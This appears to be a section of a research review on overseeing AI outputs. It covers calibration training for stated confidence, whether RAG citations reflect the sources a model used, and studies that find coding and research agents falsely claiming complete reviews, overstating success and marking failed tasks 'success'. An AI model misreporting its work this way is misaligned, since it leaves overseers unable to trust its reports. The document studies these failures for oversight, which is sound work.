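A reward for correctness alone ignores the stated confidence, so a wild guess marked 0.95 costs nothing extra. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence from the correctness reward of 1 or 0:

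reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.95 | 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975 |
| Wrong | 0.95 | 0 − 0.95² = −0.9025 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0 − 0.2² = −0.04 |

To see why honesty pays, suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q. With probability p it earns 1 − (1 − q)², and otherwise it earns −q². The average simplifies to:

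expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term penalizes any gap between the stated probability q and the true probability p, and is zero only when the two are equal. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, the model scores 0.49 on average by stating 0.7 and 0.4275 by stating 0.95. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

This second property depends on the balance between the two parts of the reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the squared error alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. The best policy under that reward is to give an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. When they restored the correctness reward but doubled the weight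 of the squared error, a deliberately wrong answer earned more reward on average only on questions the model had less than an even chance of getting right. On one set of questions with missing evidence, this model's accuracy was 53.0% on the easy ones and 9.6% on the hard ones, compared with 62.7% and 21.0% after training on correctness alone. With RLCR's equal weights, accuracy was 63.2% and 20.3%.

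Damani and colleagues tested RLCR with Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Training with RLCR instead of on correctness alone reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy barely changed (from 63.0% to 62.1%). On six other datasets, RLCR's AUROC was almost as good, at 0.68, but its calibration error was higher, at 0.21.

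In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained the same model with RLCR on maths and got weaker results, with an AUROC of 0.58 on maths and 0.54 on other subjects. Two other models did better outside maths, reaching 0.64 and 0.66. One of them, a version of Llama, got 52.1% of the maths answers right with RLCR, compared with 59.5% after training on correctness alone.

### Why the figures stay bunched together

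Some of this weakness is unavoidable. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the "probability" that RLCR rewards is the success rate among answers the model can't tell apart. If a model can't tell any of its answers apart and 70% of them are right, 0.7 is the correct confidence figure for every answer.

But training can also leave a model giving every answer the same confidence figure when it could do better. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 0.9 chance of being right and half have a 0.5 chance. Marking every answer 0.95 gives an average reward of 0.4275. Lowering every figure to 0.7 raises the reward to 0.49, and marking each answer with its actual chance of being right raises it to 0.53. More than half of the possible gain comes from lowering the shared figure, which doesn't help anyone find the errors.

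Wang and colleagues show why the remaining gain is hard to get. A model can learn that 0.3 was a good figure only if it sometimes writes 0.3. They treat the figure as a choice from a fixed list, where each option has a raw score, called a logit, that determines how likely the model is to write it. The strength of the push on each logit is:

gradient for a figure = probability of writing it × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

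The difference in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the push on a figure is at most, in size, the probability that the model writes that figure. If the model writes one figure with probability 1 − ε, the sizes of the pushes on all the figures add up to at most 2ε.

For example, suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, and the model writes 0.95 in 99% of cases and 0.3 in the other 1%. The gradient for 0.3 is about 0.004. It would be about 0.106, or 25 times as large, if the model wrote each figure half the time. In the 99-to-1 case, a group of eight responses would contain no 0.3 92% of the time, so GRPO would have no different confidence figures to compare. The same problem occurs with format rewards once every response has the tags.

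The bound shows only that learning is slow, and it treats each problem separately, whereas a real model shares its weights across problems. But the pattern did appear when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. The calibration error fell during training, but the AUROC did not rise, and the model kept choosing from a few confidence values. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, an easier maths benchmark, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. An overseer who had learned from MATH-500 how often answers with 0.9 confidence were right would have trusted the model far too much on MinervaMath.

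However, RLCR did improve the AUROC on the full set of maths benchmarks, from 0.719 for the untrained model to 0.824.

### Teaching a wider range first

Wang and colleagues propose giving the model practice with the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning. Their method, CalibSFT, has the model answer each training problem 50 times. Each response then gets a new confidence figure, halfway between the model's success rate on that problem and the response's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solved a problem 20 times out of 50, the right responses get 0.7 and the wrong ones get 0.2.

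Most of these targets were exactly 0 or 1, because the model solved many problems every time or never. So the researchers drew 349 responses for each of 100 target values. They then trained the model to imitate the confidence figures in all the responses, but the reasoning and answers only in the correct ones, so that it wouldn't learn to repeat its mistakes.

The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B over eight maths benchmarks and eight on other subjects.

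| Training | Maths accuracy | Maths calibration error | Maths AUROC | Other accuracy | Other calibration error | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

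Starting training with CalibSFT also improved the average calibration and discrimination of four other methods that train confidence. The comparison somewhat favours CalibSFT, because the models that started with it had an extra stage of training. On subjects other than maths, most of the benefit was in calibration. The AUROC rose only from 0.694 to 0.713, so a wrong answer would still get a higher confidence figure than a right one more than a quarter of the time.

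Finer confidence scales also separated right answers from wrong ones better. After CalibSFT and RLCR, the AUROC on maths was 0.863 when the model wrote a probability with two decimal places, 0.841 when it wrote a whole number from 0 to 9, and 0.796 when it chose between low, medium and high. Limiting the model to three labels therefore loses some of what it learned in training.

### Reading confidence without asking for a number

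The other approach is to take the confidence figure from inside the model. Miao and Ungar read the probe's estimate of accuracy, then adjusted the activations in a separate run so that the model's written figure matched the estimate. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, first tried a simpler change on models that had already finished training. A model writes a confidence figure by picking each digit from a set of probabilities, and the written figure loses most of that information. The researchers instead used the average implied by the digit probabilities. For Qwen3-8B trained only on correctness, this raised the AUROC on maths from 0.775 to 0.864, but the calibration error hardly changed, from 0.199 to 0.192. The averages ranked the model's answers much better than the written figures did, but they were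 still too high.

Their full method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low:

confidence = probability of the high token ÷ (probability of the high token + probability of the low token)

This number isn't sampled, so training can adjust it directly instead of waiting for the model to write a rare value. It can also take any value between 0 and 1. When answers to maths problems were ranked by confidence, the top half were right 98.6% of the time with CREDO and 95.2% of the time with written figures after RLCR.

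In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that confidence estimates can also come from the second model in PPO. That model estimates the expected reward, and it also gave a strong estimate of whether the answer was right.

All of these methods need access that an overseer may not have. Kumaran and colleagues note that most deployed models don't even reveal their token probabilities. An overseer who uses a model through a commercial interface may have only the written confidence figure.

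### What a monitor can do with the figure

Before relying on any model's confidence figures, the monitor can run Cacioli's screen on a few hundred graded answers. The screen rejects the figures outright if they have fewer than three distinct values, or if more than 95% of them fall on the same side of 0.5. Otherwise, it rejects them if at least 95% of the wrong answers have a confidence of 0.5 or more, because checking only the answers below 0.5 would then catch no more than one error in twenty. The exception is when the sample is too small to be sure.

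If a model hasn't had calibration training, a low confidence figure is a reasonable cause for a closer look, but a high one shouldn't exempt an answer from checking. Fan and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B without this training. In maths, 71.2% of the most confident half of its answers were right, compared with 70.5% of the most confident 80%, so being more selective gained almost nothing. The confidence figures were more useful on code, where 57.2% of the most confident half were right, compared with 47.8% of the most confident 80%.

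After training, a monitor can use the figure to decide which answers to accept and which to send for review. Wu and colleagues describe how to choose the threshold. If accepting a right answer gains 1 point and accepting a wrong one loses 9, accepting is worthwhile only when the answer has at least a 0.9 chance of being right. In general, a threshold of t fits a loss of t ÷ (1 − t) points for each point gained. They also tried putting the threshold in the prompt and training the model to answer only when its confidence was high enough, but the threshold had little effect on the model's behavior. Having the model output a figure and software apply the threshold worked better.

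The monitor can't always set that threshold where it is needed. In tests by Fan and colleagues, the written figures after RLCR training allowed only 15 different thresholds on maths and 12 on code, compared with 372 and 932 for CREDO. With another training method, DCPO, half of the code answers shared the highest figure, so a monitor could not have used the figures to accept only the safest tenth.

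A threshold also has to be based on graded answers to the same kind of task, and the monitor should recheck it when the task or the model changes. This is hard for an agent's work. A code review has no answer key, and all the training methods described above need answers that can be marked right or wrong. Even a well-calibrated 0.9 beside the fault in file 4 applies only to that fault and gives the overseer no information about the files the agent never opened.

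## Do required source citations show where a claim came from?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. The model then cites a passage for each claim in its answer. An overseer can ask whether the cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the model used it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the claim, and had a causal effect on the claim.

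Suppose a model says that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says the same. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already known the answer and picked a passage that matched it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. This is like writing out the reasoning for an answer after settling on it. The output would be the same in both cases, so a reader who opens the document can confirm that it exists and supports the claim, but not that the claim came from it.

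Most experiments on this question require citations in a set format. None compares required citations with optional ones, so they show how far an overseer can trust required citations, but not whether requiring them helps.

### Working links, unsupported claims

Current commercial models usually cite real, relevant pages, but those pages often don't support the claims. In *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), 14 models researched questions on the web and wrote reports with citations. Software opened each link, and a judge model decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. Across the 11 commercial models, 94 to 100% of the links worked and 81 to 96% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims.

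When Onweller and colleagues let two of the models search more by raising their limit on tool calls, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell, while the shares of working links and relevant pages both stayed above 92%.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
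| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. But the scoring is strict. A claim fails if the judge is uncertain, and a citation at the end of a passage applies to every uncited sentence before it, even ones the model may not have meant it to cover. If the models spaced their citations further apart after longer searches, this rule could also explain part of the decline.

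In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced where citation errors begin in three open-source research systems. In these systems, some agents search and summarise, and another, the orchestrator, assembles the report. Of the sentences that needed a citation, 58.7% had adequate support in AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source that did not contain it. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a general measure of quality, so a reviewer who looked only at that score would have missed the problem.

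Not every bad citation means that the claim is invented. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, and about 70% of the orchestrator's errors involved citations rather than content. It left out a citation, gave an incomplete set, or relied on notes that had no citations themselves. MS-Agent sometimes cited another agent's notes instead of a source, which is no help to a reader who can't see the notes. (The judge model's labels matched those of human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.)

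The agents that summarised one document at a time made far fewer mistakes than those that combined several. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from the sources instead of another agent's notes. In a separate test, they told it not to use information without citations. Each change raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to about 70%. The gain is promising but uncertain, because there were only 50 questions and the standard errors were three to four points.

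### Showing the model more of each source

A model may also cite badly because it has seen too little of the source. Chaganti (2026) tested this in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* with a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions. When the model saw 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400, the share of cited claims that the source supported rose from 45% to 58%. Most of the improvement came by 800 characters, and a second automatic judge confirmed the rise. When the model received papers known to be relevant instead of search results, the share rose from 37% to 58%.

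This fits with the results from Onweller and colleagues, because seeing more of each source is different from having more sources to combine. But the extra text did not help the model find relevant papers. When it worked from search results, it cited about 40% of them, however much of each one it saw. Even when the model saw 1,500 characters per source, the sources did not support 42% of its cited claims, and more than half of its sentences had no citation. Chaganti tested only one small model, and notes that an earlier study, WebCiteS, found that citations got worse when models saw full pages instead of selected snippets.

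Deployed models often read very little of what their searches return. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna searched for a question, it answered 53.6% of the time without opening any pages, relying on the short snippets in the search results. When asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, it searched once, opened nothing, and said yes, citing PayPal's own site, although Chriss's successor had taken over five months earlier.

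Walters and colleagues gave seven model configurations the same search results. The cited page contradicted the answer in 6.4% of cases where the model had read only snippets, compared with 2.3% where it had opened the page. This difference might arise because the models opened fewer pages on certain kinds of question, but another test suggests that reading the page matters. Gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the page was in the prompt.

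### The planting test

Whether a model used the source it cites is harder to test. Wallat and colleagues copied a few words from a model's answer into a passage it had not cited for that claim, then checked whether the citation moved there. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One of their cases went as follows:

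1. The model received five passages and the question of who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article about Ledger that mentions the role.
2. The researchers added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. They left everything else unchanged, including passage 1.
3. The model gave the same answer again, but this time it cited passage 4.

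The planted words don't identify Ledger's role, and the rest of passage 4 mentions neither him nor the film. The model apparently matched the wording without checking whether the passage answered the question.

In the original test, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a model from the company Cohere that was built for cited answers. It cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document, in 57% when it was a relevant passage the model had not cited, and in 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These figures have no control. The model might have cited some of the passages without the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan also measured how often that happens and subtracted it:

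effect of planting = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another claim. The researchers picked these passages because they had a citation, so Qwen cited them 100% of the time without the planted words, counting a citation anywhere in the answer. With the planted words, the rate fell to between 79 and 90%, which would look alarming without the control.

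For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the control is zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt and the model, which always picked the most likely token, repeats its original answer. A random passage needs a separate control run because the researchers change the passage as well as adding words. Without planted words, the models cited random passages in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

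### Training on correct answers does not fix the citations

Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents. Other researchers had trained these agents from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers. The table shows how often the citation moved to a retrieved passage the model had not cited before.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
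|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

On the first three datasets, which use Wikipedia, the base model's citation followed the planted words for 145 of 1,123 claims, or about one in eight. The rate was much lower on RAGTruth, which has web text and longer answers, so a rate from one dataset doesn't show how a model behaves in general.

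None of the agents was significantly better than the base model, and R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth. This makes sense, because an agent that found the right answer got the same reward even if it cited the wrong passage.

The experiment could have missed a modest improvement. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, which is half the base model's rate on NQ and more than its rate on RAGTruth. On NQ, the confidence interval for Search-R1 runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages, although they were trained to run their own searches. All the agents came from one 7-billion-parameter model, so other models may respond differently to this kind of training.

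Khan and Bhuyan also point out that a model citing the passage with the planted words may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since that passage now contains words from the claim. They did not check by hand how often this explains the change. The prompt also required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could not cite both passages. This format may have made the citation more likely to move.

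The planting test shows how easily a citation moves, but not where the answer came from. The model may have taken Ledger's name from passage 1 both times. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) offers a possible explanation for how a citation can move while the answer stays the same. Van Dort and Heuss compared runs of Llama-3.1-8B in which the document was either relevant ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") or irrelevant, and copied internal activations from one run to the other. Copying the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the citation, although the question was the same in both runs. The model's internal representation of the answer had less influence on the citation.

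Van Dort and Heuss conclude that whether the model cites a source may depend on name matching that runs in parallel with working out the answer. When they amplified the parts of the model involved in citing, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had missed, and its answers hardly changed. This helped much less on harder questions with several documents, where the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%. They tested only one model, and larger ones may work differently.

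### Changing the fact in the source

Changing a fact in the source passages tests more directly where an answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) chose a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that gives the false number must have used the passages, and one that repeats the original is answering from memory.

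When the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the correct year, 1037, but misleadingly cited two of those passages for it. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, it gave that incorrect year, and its citation showed where the date came from.

Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims tested came from memory. In the four larger models, at least 89% of these claims had a citation, about the same share as for claims that came from the passages. The rates are lower than those of Wallat and colleagues partly because the tests measure different things. An early version of the test left the original numbers in the passages' titles, where the model could still read them. Fixing this cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

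The rate also depends on how believable the false number is. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. The higher figure partly reflects good judgement, since it is sensible to reject an absurd date. In about a quarter of all cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false number but also stated the one it remembered and warned that the source looked wrong. An overseer could learn more from that warning than from the citation.

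Abbas and colleagues also varied the number of worked examples of cited answers in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 5.4% of the time with no examples and 12.6% with four. They suggest that a model that cites more readily has more citable claims to get wrong. This is the closest the evidence comes to testing the citation requirement itself, and it suggests that teaching a model the citation format doesn't make it rely more on the sources.

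### Can software detect an unused source?

Abbas and colleagues found that programs that check whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at spotting claims a model had made from memory. They argue that this is unavoidable because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That is true of ordinary passages, but it doesn't explain their result, because they had removed the correct number from every passage. None of the passages cited for Qwen2.5-7B's 35 claims from memory contained the number in the answer, so a simple search for that number would have caught all 35. The result mainly shows that the checking programs were weak.

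Searching for numbers has limits too. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which checks numbers in papers written by AI agents, notes that the same value can appear in many experimental results and mean something different in each.

Another approach is to remove a source and see whether the answer changes, like the causal test in the twelve-file review, which removes the cited lines. Abbas and colleagues found that this only weakly distinguished claims drawn from memory from claims drawn from the passages, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67. If two passages give the same date, removing one makes little difference even if the model used it. The model may also fall back on its memory once the passage is gone. So an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the source.

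Deleting sources can also reveal influences that the citations leave out. In one example from *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026), the citations passed an audit, but one cited document had little effect on the output and seven uncited ones changed it. This is only an illustration, because the method sets the threshold for each question so that about half of the documents count as influential.

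The best detector that Abbas and colleagues tried compared the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages. It averaged an AUROC of 0.79, but this wasn't good enough to act on. If missing a claim from memory is c times as costly as a false alarm, flagging pays only when:

share of flags that are correct > 1 ÷ (1 + c)

If a miss and a false alarm count equally, flagging helps only when more than half of the flags are correct, and the best model reached 45%. If a miss counts three times as much, the threshold falls to a quarter. With that weighting, flagging reduced the weighted total of errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by less than 8% for every other model.

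The detector performs poorly because it measures what information the model has stored rather than what information it used. Qwen2.5-7B could give the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases.

### Does it matter which source the model used?

A reader checking a fact usually doesn't need to know whether the model used the cited source. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish a corroborative source, which supports a claim, from a contributive one, which influenced the output. A corroborative source would support the same claim from any model, or from a person. A reader who wants to know when the Seljuk Empire began needs a reliable history that gives the date as 1037, even if the model never used it. The reader can also look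 for a better source than the one the model chose.

Auditing how a system works is different. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a legal document written by a model. A lawyer can check it against local law using sources the model never saw, but has to know what influenced the model to find out which documents it borrowed from. (They define contributive sources in terms of training data, while Abbas and colleagues apply the idea to retrieved passages.)

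Suppose a journal retracts a study, and a company wants to know which of its AI-written reports need revising. A search for reports that cite the study will miss any that it influenced without a citation, and will include some that would have reached the same conclusion without it. The list of citations is enough to correct the references, but to find every conclusion that depended on the study, the company would have to rerun the reports with the study removed or altered. Even then, other sources or the model's memory could hide its influence.

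Whether a model uses the sources it cites also matters for predicting when it will fail. A model that answers from memory and one that reads its sources can give the same answers, with the same citations, until the facts change. When a company replaces its CEO, only the model that reads its sources will name the new one. An overseer who has checked only whether the sources support the answers won't know until then which kind of model they have. They would find out sooner by altering the facts in a sample of sources, provided the changes are small enough to be believable.

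## Do agents' work reports say truthfully what the agents did?

A work report is easier to check than a reason or a confidence figure, because the software that runs an agent usually logs every tool call. In 2026, several research groups compared agents' reports with records of what happened and found rates of false reporting from 0.1% to more than 75%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the groups counted and what total they divided by.

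### Hundreds of files and a one-page brief

OverclaimBench, the benchmark Smyth and colleagues built for their file reviews, has five tasks. Three involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of a company's cloud infrastructure (100 files), and a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files). In the other two, the agent checks 240 mathematical proofs or plans a software team's next round of work from a backlog of 519 documents. The agent must write a one-page brief and say how it scoped the review. The prompts apply no pressure, the tools work, and all of a task's files fit in the context window of every commercial model tested.

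This is close to a test of a required section, because the agents were asked for a scope statement. But every agent was asked, so the results can't show whether asking made the reports more or less honest.

Smyth and colleagues ran eight commercial models in their makers' own coding tools and four open-weight models in Claude Code, 20 times per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as touched by the same lenient rule as before, which required only one unique line. When a run left any file untouched, a judge model read the agent's brief and the list of untouched files, then decided whether the agent had disclosed the gap, left it unmentioned, or falsely claimed a complete review. The judge saw the same material eight times and reached the same verdict every time for 91.1% of these runs. This shows that the judge was consistent but doesn't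 show that its verdicts were accurate. Most of the disagreements were between the two misleading categories, leaving the gap unmentioned and falsely claiming a complete review.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. In 52.8% of them it falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the untouched files.

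| Model | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed complete | Gap not disclosed | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
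| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a file doesn't show its text to the model, and the agent never opened 85 of the modules. Claude Opus 5 gave an honest report in one run on the same tasks. It read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, said so, and named 113 unread ones as the main gap in its review.

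An agent doesn't always need to open every file, and a good engineer might search a large codebase for known problems instead. The benchmark counts that approach as honest if the agent describes it. The benchmark misses some exaggeration because its definition of a touched file is lenient. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6-sol said it had read all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of their lines, and the benchmark still counts its review as complete.

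Each task also contained between one and four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that touched every file. Agents that didn't mention a gap missed 42.0%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most, 76.8%, so the false claim isn't what makes a review worse. Agents missed defects mainly because they hadn't fully read the evidence. They reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read, and 1.8% of the rest. But when an agent falsely claims a complete review, the reader doesn't know to look again, as they would after an admission.

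Making agents read more reduced the number of misleading reports but did not make the agents more candid. In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to give parts of the work to subagents (additional agents that report back to the main one) in 600 runs, and prohibited this in another 600. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of those reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. An overseer would still have been better off, because the total number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183.

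Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and made them large because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, and an agent with only twelve files to read would probably do better.

### Reports from real coding sessions

Developers who use agents for everyday work also get false reports. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They compared 435 reports with the logs and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the logs contradicted or that went beyond what the logs supported.

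A long report has more chances to contain an error, so this doesn't mean that more than a third of what the agents wrote was wrong. Yang and colleagues built a checking program called FaithDetector, and its accuracy figures imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims used to test it were unfaithful.

To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, they used a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. They sorted these into four overlapping categories.

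| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported 14 pending instead of 10 |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent said its fix was already in a pull request (a proposed set of changes) that had closed over an hour before the fix existed |
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong repository |
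| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed missing sound on one specific function, although its tests had not isolated the cause |

Most of these reports describe real work. In the "Done" case, the tests passed and the agent did send its changes. An overseer who checked the log for only those two facts would have accepted the report, because the error was in the destination.

The shares cover errors that users noticed, which may not be typical. A developer soon notices an unfixed bug but may never recount the to-do files, so reports that overstate success may be overrepresented. The sessions also come from public projects whose developers agreed to logging, and company codebases may differ. Resolving a disputed claim took 4.3 further user turns on average and a median of 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time.

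Users also complain that agents misreport their work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified failures that users reported and found that 10.3% involved an agent misrepresenting what it had done. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged but reported updating it. Because the 10.3% is a share of complaints, it can't show how often agents misreport their work.

### Why leaving things out is not always dishonest

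Coding agents leave most of their actions out of their reports. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) matched the claims in each agent's final message to the actions in its log for 5,115 sessions from SWE-chat. On average, the message referred to 9.4% of the actions.

The reports could hardly have covered a much larger share of the actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match at most one action, so a report of that length can't cover more than 7% of such a session. Much of an agent's log is routine, such as opening a file or searching for a function's name. A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log and no more useful to the reader.

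If an agent asked to review twelve files skips three and doesn't say so, its report misleads the reader. Leaving out that it searched for the word "invoice" misleads nobody. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich count both as omissions, while Smyth and colleagues count only the failure to disclose skipped files. This is why the first study can report that agents omit more than 90% of their actions, and the second that they fail to disclose the gap in 27.5% of incomplete reviews.

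The share of the log that a report omits is also a weak warning sign. Reports on code that developers later changed or removed had omitted only 1.6 percentage points more of the log than other reports did. Even an honest report is a poor substitute for the log. A model that tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone scored about 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

It is more useful to ask whether a reader can tell from the report what state the task is in. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) tests this by comparing how well the same questions can be answered from an agent's report and from a record of its execution. In a file review, the most important question is which files the agent did not read, and a required field listing them would answer it directly. The agent would also have to state what it might otherwise leave out, and a reader could check that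 statement against the log. None of these experiments tested such a field.

### When the status field says success

In some systems, the work report is a single required value. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in shopping, payment, music and other apps, an agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field. Separate tests check whether the apps ended up in the right state. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared the reported statuses with the test results.

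Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome. Their status fields would pass any check of the report's form but gave an overseer no information about whether the task had worked. The other two designs sometimes wrote "fail", but they marked 1,425 of their 1,879 failed runs with a status (75.8%) as successes. The models were GPT-4o and others of its generation or older, so current models may do better.

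Advani found the same problem in newer models in τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation. The agent's closing message claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and about 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks. Across all three domains, the rate ranged by model from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check whether the problem is fixed, which may discourage or correct false claims. But telecom was the only domain with such a check, and it had just 15 false successes, so something else about the tasks could explain the difference.

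These rates include honest mistakes, such as when an agent misunderstands a request, makes the wrong change and reports that it has finished. Smyth and colleagues would not call that overclaiming, but an overseer who relies on the status field would still wrongly believe that the requested work was done.

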